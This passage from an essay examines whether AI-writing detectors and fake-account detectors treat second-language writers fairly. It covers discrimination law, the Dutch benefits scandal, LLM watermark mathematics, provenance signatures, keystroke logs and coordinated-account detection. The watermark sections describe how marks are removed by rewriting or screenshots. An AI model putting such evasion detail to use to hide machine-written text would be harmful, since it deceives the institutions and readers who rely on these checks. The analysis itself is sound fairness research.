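Intention and knowledge also matter. Moreau gives the example of a state that bars people from mainly Muslim countries because they are likely to be Muslim, which she counts as treating them differently because of their race or religion. A company that deletes its nationality field and picks phone prefixes to get the same result has done something similar, but a vendor that never suspected unequal error rates has not. However, the Stanford study made the risk for second-language writers widely known in 2023, so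 a vendor or university that has not checked since then can no longer call the effect unexpected. Judging people by phrasing is therefore less objectionable than using a nationality field only if someone has measured the errors it causes and tried to reduce them.

### The law in the United States

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule affects one group disproportionately. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most universities. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) explains that Education Department regulations had extended this to disparate impact since the 1970s. A school whose policy burdened one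 group more than others had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under the disparate impact regulations, so only the government could enforce them.

In November 2024 the US Department of Education applied civil rights law to AI detectors in *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In one example, a teacher runs a class's book reports through a free online detector. It flags the reports of the class's only two English learners, who did not cheat, and the teacher fails them. The principal trusts the software over a student's objections. The department wrote that it would likely have reason to investigate, because the two students might be unable to participate equally in the school's teaching. In another example, a principal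 defends a disciplinary risk score by saying the software has no information about race, and the department would likely have reason to investigate that school too.

The document never had the force of law, and the department has since formally rescinded it. The rules it relied on have also changed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that December the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations. The US Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed it from the rules for schools and universities from 24 July 2026.

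In *U.S. Department of Education Removes Disparate-Impact from Title VI Regulations*, the US Department of Education argues that the old disparate-impact rules let statistics alone establish a violation and pushed schools towards racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education organisations condemned their removal and called for the protection's immediate reinstatement in a joint statement, National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Nixon Peabody expects a court challenge, partly because the department issued the rule without asking for public comment.

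If Linh studied in the United States, a federal complaint based only on a gap in error rates would now probably fail. She would have to show intent, which is more than the moral argument requires. For example, she could show that a lecturer ran only foreign students' essays through the detector. Proof that the university knew about the gap and kept using the detector would not be enough by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

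Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts among the states whose laws may still cover discriminatory effects. Job applicants can also sue privately over disparate impact under Title VII, so an employer that screens writing samples with a detector still runs a legal risk. Title VII covers employment, so it generally doesn't protect freelancers such as the ghostwriter Sally McGraw.

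### The law in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers both direct and indirect discrimination, and its definition of race includes nationality and national origins. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait, and an institution generally cannot justify it with statistics. In 2004 the House of Lords applied the same principle, under earlier law, to British immigration officers at Prague airport who had questioned Roma travellers more suspiciously because Roma were much more likely to claim asylum on arrival. The judges held that this was unlawful even if the suspicion had a statistical basis.

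Indirect discrimination covers a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution shows that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Using a detector that flags second-language writers more often would fall under this definition, since first language is closely tied to national origin. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion test that ethnic-minority staff passed less often. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why. That would help Linh, who cannot inspect the detector, but she would need figures on its errors by group, which few universities have collected.

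Public bodies have a duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. The duty also applies to universities, so a university that relies on the vendor's advertising when it buys a detector may breach it too.

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those meant to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. A detector that scans exam answers plausibly qualifies, but it is less clear that one scanning coursework does. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the Act does not treat every AI system used in education as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and, where appropriate,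 tell buyers how well the system performs for particular groups.

The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market can benefit from a grace period. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis in data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias, which removes one excuse for not measuring errors by group.

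The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and forbids them to decide appeals by automated means alone. It protects users in the EU, so it would not help Tunde in Lagos.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The best-documented use of nationality to predict fraud comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and recovers it from parents who were not entitled to it. From 2013, it used a program to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that the program included the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) called this discrimination and racial profiling.

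The office also kept data on Dutch citizens who had a second nationality. It should have deleted this data in 2014, but more than 1.4 million people were still registered in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). A separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters also fed into the benefit scores. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, officials had paid particular attention to people with Turkish or Moroccan nationality. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) describes an internal investigation that found the office had instructed staff to use nationality and appearance as criteria for fraud risk.

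A high score could have severe consequences. For years the office demanded the full benefit back over small faults such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them with low incomes or a migrant background, and demanded tens of thousands of euros from some. Families lost homes and jobs, and the authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

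If officials check a larger share of non-Dutch parents' applications, they will find errors in a larger share of them, even if everyone makes errors at the same rate. Suppose 10% of applications in each group contain an error, and the office checks 40% of the non-Dutch applications and 10% of the others. It will find errors in 4% of non-Dutch applications and 1% of the rest. Anyone who took those figures as the true error rates would conclude that non-Dutch parents were four times as likely to make errors. A program trained on such records could learn the same bias and still appear accurate when checked against them.

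The Dutch privacy regulator ruled against the tax office's use of dual-nationality data without having to settle whether nationality predicted anything. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's summary, it found that the office did not need the data to assess claims, fight organised fraud or score risk automatically. In 2020 it called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", and in November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The tax office told Pinsent Masons that it had stopped using the data in the risk model in October 2018 and had deleted them all by mid-2020. In April 2022 the regulator imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over the tax office's blacklist, which often held wrong details and led officials to treat innocent people as fraudsters.

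## Evidence that does not depend on who the person is

People who look for machine-written text and fake accounts can also use evidence that is not based on a person's origins. A text generator can mark its own output, and software can sign the files it makes. Students can show their drafts or answer questions about their work, and platforms can compare what accounts do. All of this evidence has gaps, and language or origin can still affect most of it indirectly.

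### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a text generator adds so that a checker with the right key can recognise its output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed the best-known method, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes its steps. Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The split varies between contexts but is always the same for a given context. The generator then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and chooses as usual.

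Suppose two words fit equally well and only one is green. With a bonus of 2, the green word becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so the generator picks it 88% of the time. The bonus has less effect when only one word fits well. If the model gives "hand" a probability of 98% after "on the other", the generator still picks it 87% of the time when "hand" is red and the only alternative is green. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to find but the text worse.

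The checker needs the key but not the language model. It works out which tokens were green at each position and counts them. If T is the number of tokens, γ the green share of the vocabulary and G the number of green tokens in the text, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who wrote 200 tokens without the generator should use about 100 green ones. With 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 75,000 texts. The evidence grows with length. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 3.0 for 100 tokens and 8.5 for 800.

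### Why a plain style does not trigger it

A perplexity score depends on the writer's choice of words, so it can penalise people with a modest vocabulary. The green list works like a secret coin toss for each word, so a common word is as likely to be green as a rare one. A learner who knows 2,000 English words and a novelist should therefore both average 100 green tokens in 200. Correcting the learner's grammar doesn't change that average.

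The formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, which is wrong for repeated phrases. If "on the other hand" appears four times, its tokens have the same colours each time (apart from the first few, whose colours depend on what came before). In an extreme case, a 200-token text consists of 50 different combinations of context and token, each used four times. The chance of 130 or more green tokens then rises from one in 75,000 to about one in 60. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the checker would flag 10% of texts like this. Learners who rely on memorised phrases could be wrongly flagged more often than other writers. Counting each combination only once fixes the problem, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing the method.

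Dao and colleagues found that a watermark's false positive rate can depend on the provider's key. The advertised rate is an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but the provider draws one key and uses it on everything. The average could be 1% even if 90% of keys never flag human text and the rest flag 10% of it. The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each watermark. OpenAI's method, which they rebuilt from its technical report, averaged close to the advertised 1%, but some keys far exceeded it. Across all the watermarks, the worst key wrongly flagged more than 40% of one kind of unmarked content.

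With a fixed key, writing style can affect the result again. Suppose a writer uses the same 20 combinations of words in every 200-token text, and 15 of them happen to be green under the provider's key. About one writer in 50 would be at least this unlucky. A detector with a nominal false positive rate of 1% would have about a 4% chance of wrongly flagging each of this writer's texts. If people who learned English in the same classrooms share those phrases, the key could raise the false positive rate for all of them. A provider could check for this by running human-written essays from many countries through the detector before adopting a key.

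The researchers propose requiring more evidence. If the average false positive rate over keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average higher. The 0.5% chance of a bad key plus the rate of at most 0.5% for the others gives a total risk of at most 1%. In the green-list example, the checker would need about 129 green tokens in 200 instead of 117. Dao and colleagues found that this reduces detection only slightly for most watermarks.

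### The marks that companies now use

To add Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, the generator draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and gives each a secret score that depends on the key and the preceding words. It then compares the candidates in rounds, favouring higher scores. In a simplified version with one round, two different candidates each score 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the generator picks the one with the higher score. The chosen word scores 1 three times out of four, while a word chosen by a person scores 1 half the time. The checker looks for this excess of 1s.

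Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark influences only choices between words Claude would have considered anyway. Google tested its version on part of the traffic to its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

SynthID-Text avoids the problem of repeated phrases by choosing the next word without the watermark when a context recurs (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). But the detector that Google probably uses has no formula for how human writing should score. Its threshold comes from a sample of unmarked texts, much like the thresholds that Janga and Zhan set for short passages. For a fixed key, this works only if the new text resembles the sample. On Python code, every key that Dao and colleagues tried exceeded the advertised false-positive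 rate. Code is an extreme case, but a later version of the same text collection also caused errors. A provider that sets its threshold on news articles therefore can't assume that the rate holds for learners' essays. The researchers tested web text and code, so the size of the difference for learners' essays is unknown.

Watermarking was an experiment until the EU's AI Act made it a duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

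A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that signatories must, where necessary, use at least two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and metadata, and offer a way to detect them. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

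The companies have complied at different speeds. By December 2026, Anthropic was marking text from most of its current and older models worldwide. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that in October OpenAI offered software developers its watermark as an option and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks.

### What a mark misses

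A detector finds only one provider's marks. Anthropic's key can't show whether a different company's chatbot wrote a text, and some generators add no mark. A university that wanted to cover five providers would need five detectors, and each would add false positives.

Detectors also miss some short texts and many edited ones. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since thoroughly rewriting a chatbot's essay has a good chance of removing the mark.

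An accused writer also has little chance to check a positive result. Anthropic has opened its detector to organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and educational institutions, and to some companies, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A university could therefore have a result that its student can't reproduce. OpenAI also planned to give researchers access first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

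Outside tests can't yet replace access to the detector. Desyatirikov tried to determine, without the key, whether Claude's text was watermarked. A published test failed in ten configurations on a model that Anthropic said was watermarked. One possible reason is that the test made the model copy a phrase from the prompt. If the watermark treats copied phrases as repeats, it switches off where the test measures it. A redesigned test found a clear shift in the watermarked model's word choices and none in two models that were not watermarked at the time. But the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests, more often for some contexts than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. A student can't settle whether one essay is watermarked if a specialist with thousands of responses can't settle it for a whole model.

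### Why a perfect mark can still be unfair

In 2024 OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), was that the mark might stigmatize the use of AI as a writing aid, which could harm non-native English speakers. Even a perfect detector would flag these writers more often, because they have more reason to polish their English with a chatbot. People who treat the mark as a sign of cheating would then suspect them even if they had broken no rule.

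The concern extends beyond students. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that companies that use Claude only to clean up or translate their own press releases may end up with marked documents. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie examined 1,500 TOEFL essays with three levels of AI help, concluded that watermarks could give second-language writers a "digital accent" by flagging legitimate help, and proposed a method for reducing such flags. The published abstract gives no rates, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

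How much of the mark a polished essay carries depends on how many words the chatbot chose. Anthropic explains that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the mark can sit only in those corrections, which may be too few to detect. The green-list formula shows where this stops being true. Suppose that 75% of the words a chatbot chooses are green, compared with 50% of the writer's own, and that it chose a share s of the words. The expected score is then

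z = 0.5 × s × √T.

At the stricter threshold of about 4.06, a 1,000-token essay will typically trigger the detector once about 26% of its words come from the chatbot. For a 10,000-token dissertation, 8% is enough. A student who accepts small changes throughout a dissertation may therefore trigger the detector, even though the same rate of changes would not do so in a short essay.

The mark reflects the author's contribution least when the text is a translation. If a Vietnamese researcher writes a paper in Vietnamese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole text carries the mark even though the argument is entirely the researcher's. Anthropic accepts that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

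One reply is that the mark would carry no stigma if rules separated polishing from authorship. The European Commission (2026) draws a similar line for companies in its guidelines, which exempt grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation from the marking duty, but not paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The exemption gives the translator's client limited help, because Anthropic marks such text even though the law allows companies to leave it unmarked.

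The reply is right about what institutions should punish, but a rule that allows polishing is hard to enforce with a mark alone. A student who had a chatbot write the essay can say it only polished a draft, and the mark fits both accounts. A ban on polishing is easier to enforce, but it takes away help that second-language writers need more than native speakers do. An institution that allows polishing therefore needs to see the work that existed before the student used the chatbot.

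Even with this problem, a well-calibrated mark would be much better for learners who write without help. An essay by Linh, the invented student whose own work a detector flagged, would carry no mark, however closely her phrasing resembled a chatbot's. The risk of being flagged would depend on using a certain tool instead of writing in a certain way. People can at least choose whether to use the tool, though second-language writers lose more by avoiding it.

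### Signed records of where a file came from

Images, recordings and documents can carry a signed record of their origin. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include software companies and camera manufacturers. When a program makes or edits a file, it writes a short record of what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the file or the record, at least one of these checks fails.

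OpenAI argues that signed metadata has no false positives. That is statistically right, since a genuine photograph can't acquire a company's signature by chance, whoever took it. But a valid signature can still mislead a careless reader. Claude's signature on a file shows that Claude made or processed it, and Claude may only have converted a person's chart to another format.

Taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format can remove the records, so a missing record proves nothing. They are also of little use for essays, because copying text into another document does not copy its metadata.

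Signed records could disadvantage people in poorer countries if editors came to expect them. A journalist with a new camera could attach a record to every photograph, while a witness with an old phone could not. Records that name the author or the place would also endanger people who need anonymity. The European Commission's guidelines tell providers not to process information about who created a piece of content to mark it, and Anthropic's records contain nothing that identifies the user.

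### Drafts, edit histories and keystrokes

A writer suspected of using AI can respond by showing how they produced the work, which researchers call process evidence. A student's drafts and highlighted readings persuaded Hahn, the instructor in The Markup's report, that Turnitin had made a mistake. A word processor's edit history shows when each passage appeared and how it changed, and keystroke records log the time of every key press. Someone composing a text usually pauses, deletes and goes back, while someone copying from another window tends to type steadily from beginning to end or paste whole paragraphs.

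Unlike a watermark, a document's edit history can support a writer's claim that a chatbot only polished the text, if it contains a complete rough draft followed by a single pasted revision. It is not proof, since a determined cheat could type out a chatbot's essay and make changes along the way.

Typing patterns differ by first language, because composing in a second language is slower. In *Fluency in Writing* (2001), Chenoweth and Hayes had 13 American students write essays in English and in the French or German they were studying. As the students gained experience in a language, they wrote faster and in longer bursts and revised less often. The study compared the same people writing in both languages, so differences in personality or typing skill can't explain the result. Brizan, Goodkind and colleagues (2015) identified non-native speakers of English better than chance from short samples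 by about 350 typists, although they used word choice as well as timing.

These differences might protect learners from some wrong flags, because pauses and revisions look like composition. But a learner who first writes a draft by hand or in another language, and then types a clean English version, will leave a record that looks like copying. Jiang and colleagues (2024) at ETS built detectors from keystroke records of a large writing test and checked them for fairness. The detectors wrongly flagged men slightly more often than women, a difference the researchers called negligible. People writing at home vary much more in their habits than people taking such a test, who all use the same software under the same time limit.

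A missing record is also weaker evidence of cheating for some groups than for others. Suppose 36% of a group's flagged essays are genuine, as in the earlier example, and that 80% of honest writers and 20% of cheats can show a convincing record of their work. A student with a record is then 69% likely to be innocent, and a student without one is 12% likely to be. If only half of honest second-language writers have a record, because the others work on paper or in their first language, a second-language student without one is 26% likely to be innocent. A committee that uses 12% for everyone will be too harsh on these students. Universities can reduce the problem by telling students before an assignment which records to keep, and by never treating a missing record as proof of cheating.

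Edit histories and keystroke logs intrude heavily on students' privacy. An edit history shows every sentence the student deleted. Typing rhythm is distinctive enough that some security systems use it to recognise people, so a university that stores keystrokes has biometric data on its students. Students give up much less privacy if they keep their own records and show them only if someone questions their work.

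### Asking the writer

An examiner can also ask students to explain their argument, defend a source or apply the idea to a new case. This tests understanding rather than authorship, so a student who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may pass, and an honest student may fail because of nerves. But many institutions care more about understanding, and for them an oral examination is a suitable test whether or not a chatbot was involved.

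Spoken evidence lets accent influence the judgement again. In 1992, Rubin played students a recorded lecture by a native speaker of American English while they looked at a photograph of either a white or an Asian woman. Students who saw the Asian woman tended to hear a foreign accent, and they scored lower on a comprehension test. An examiner's expectations may therefore affect the judgement even when the student has no foreign accent.

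Evidence from real examinations is mixed. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) randomly assigned 99 British biology students to answer the same questions orally or in writing. Those who answered orally got better marks, and the researchers found no evidence that particular groups were at a disadvantage. But with 99 students, they could easily have missed a moderate penalty for foreign accents.

Esmail and Roberts (2013) found a less reassuring result in the examinations for British general practitioners, which include a practical test with actors as patients. Among doctors who had trained in the UK, the odds of failing this test at the first attempt were about 3.5 times as high for ethnic minority candidates as for white candidates, even after controlling for age, sex and marks on a written test. The gap was much larger for minority candidates who had trained abroad. This does not prove that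 examiners were biased, because the practical test also measures skills that the written one does not. In 2014 the High Court ruled that the examination was lawful. Still, the gap is large enough that a university can't assume that a conversation is neutral.

Some precautions take little effort. The examiner can prepare the questions in advance, mark only the content of the answers, and allow time to think or to write a reply. A second examiner can judge the answers from a transcript, without hearing the accent. Examining everyone, or a random sample, also prevents any disparity in a detector's flags from affecting who is interviewed.

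### Accounts that act together

A single fake account can look entirely ordinary, but someone who runs thousands of them usually automates the work, and this leaves traces in the timing. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that searched for such traces on Facebook and Instagram. It compares pairs of accounts by what they did and when. Two actions match if, for example, both accounts liked the same page within a few hours of each other, or logged in from the same IP address at around the same time. The similarity of two accounts is

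number of matching actions / number of different actions by either account.

If two accounts each liked ten pages and six of the likes match, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Two strangers may both like a popular page on the same day, but their likes rarely keep matching for weeks. SynchroTrap groups accounts that stay similar over time and flags the large groups. It does not require the language or country of anyone involved.

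Within one month, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million malicious accounts. In manual checks, between zero and 1% of flags were wrong, depending on the type of action. The error rate was highest for page likes, where 1% of the roughly 730,000 flagged accounts is about 7,300 people. Some of the correct flags will also have affected innocent people, because attackers use stolen accounts as well as fake ones. Owners of stolen accounts need a way to recover them without being penalised.

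The checks covered accounts that the system flagged, so they do not show how many it missed. A person who runs one fake account by hand, such as a romance scammer, does not leave this kind of trace.

Shared internet connections and news sources can still make an honest community look coordinated, and a detector's features can make this worse. LinkedIn's system for finding clusters of fake accounts (Xiao, Freeman and Hwa, 2015) grouped new accounts by IP address and registration date, then used a classifier to judge each group as a whole. The classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on accounts like those in its training data and 0.95 on later ones. One of its features was whether all the names in the group were rare on LinkedIn. If 30 Ethiopian nurses registered during a training course at one hospital, they would share a connection and a date, and their names might all be rare on the network. A company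 could reduce this risk by relying on what accounts do after they register, and by measuring wrong flags separately for networks such as universities and hostels.

Looking for coordinated accounts reduces every user's privacy, because the platform must log everyone's actions and connections to find the few who act together. Platforms already keep much of this data for security, but outside researchers usually see only public posts. They can find accounts that publish the same message at the same time, but they can't see whether the accounts share a device. Coordination is not deceptive in itself. Fans and protesters organise openly, so an investigator still has to show that the accounts hide who controls them.

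### Choosing and combining the evidence

The table compares the options. The last column lists how language, origin or circumstances can still affect the result.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Cost in privacy | How group traits return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular provider's model chose many of the words | Unmarked models, short texts, heavy rewriting | Low | Polishing and translation; an unlucky key or unrepresentative calibration texts |
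| Signed record | A particular program made or processed the file | Files without a record, copied text | Low, unless it names people or places | Access to newer devices |
| Drafts and edit history | How the text developed | Work on paper; a staged history | Medium | Drafting in another language |
| Keystroke records | Whether someone typed as if composing | Text composed elsewhere and typed in | High | Slower typing in a second language |
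| Oral examination | Whether the student understands the work | Who wrote it | Low, unless recorded | Accent, fluency and the examiner's expectations |
| Coordinated behaviour | Accounts act together | Single accounts run by hand | Medium to high | Shared connections, news sources and rare names |

A watermark test is a useful second check on a trained detector because the watermark test's errors depend mainly on its key, not on the writer's style. If a trained detector's flag is wrong 36% of the time, and an independent watermark test with a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate also flags the essay, the chance that the student wrote it without AI help falls below 1%. But both methods can flag an essay that a chatbot only polished, so the result doesn't show whether the argument is the student's own. A draft or a short conversation about the essay is better evidence of that.
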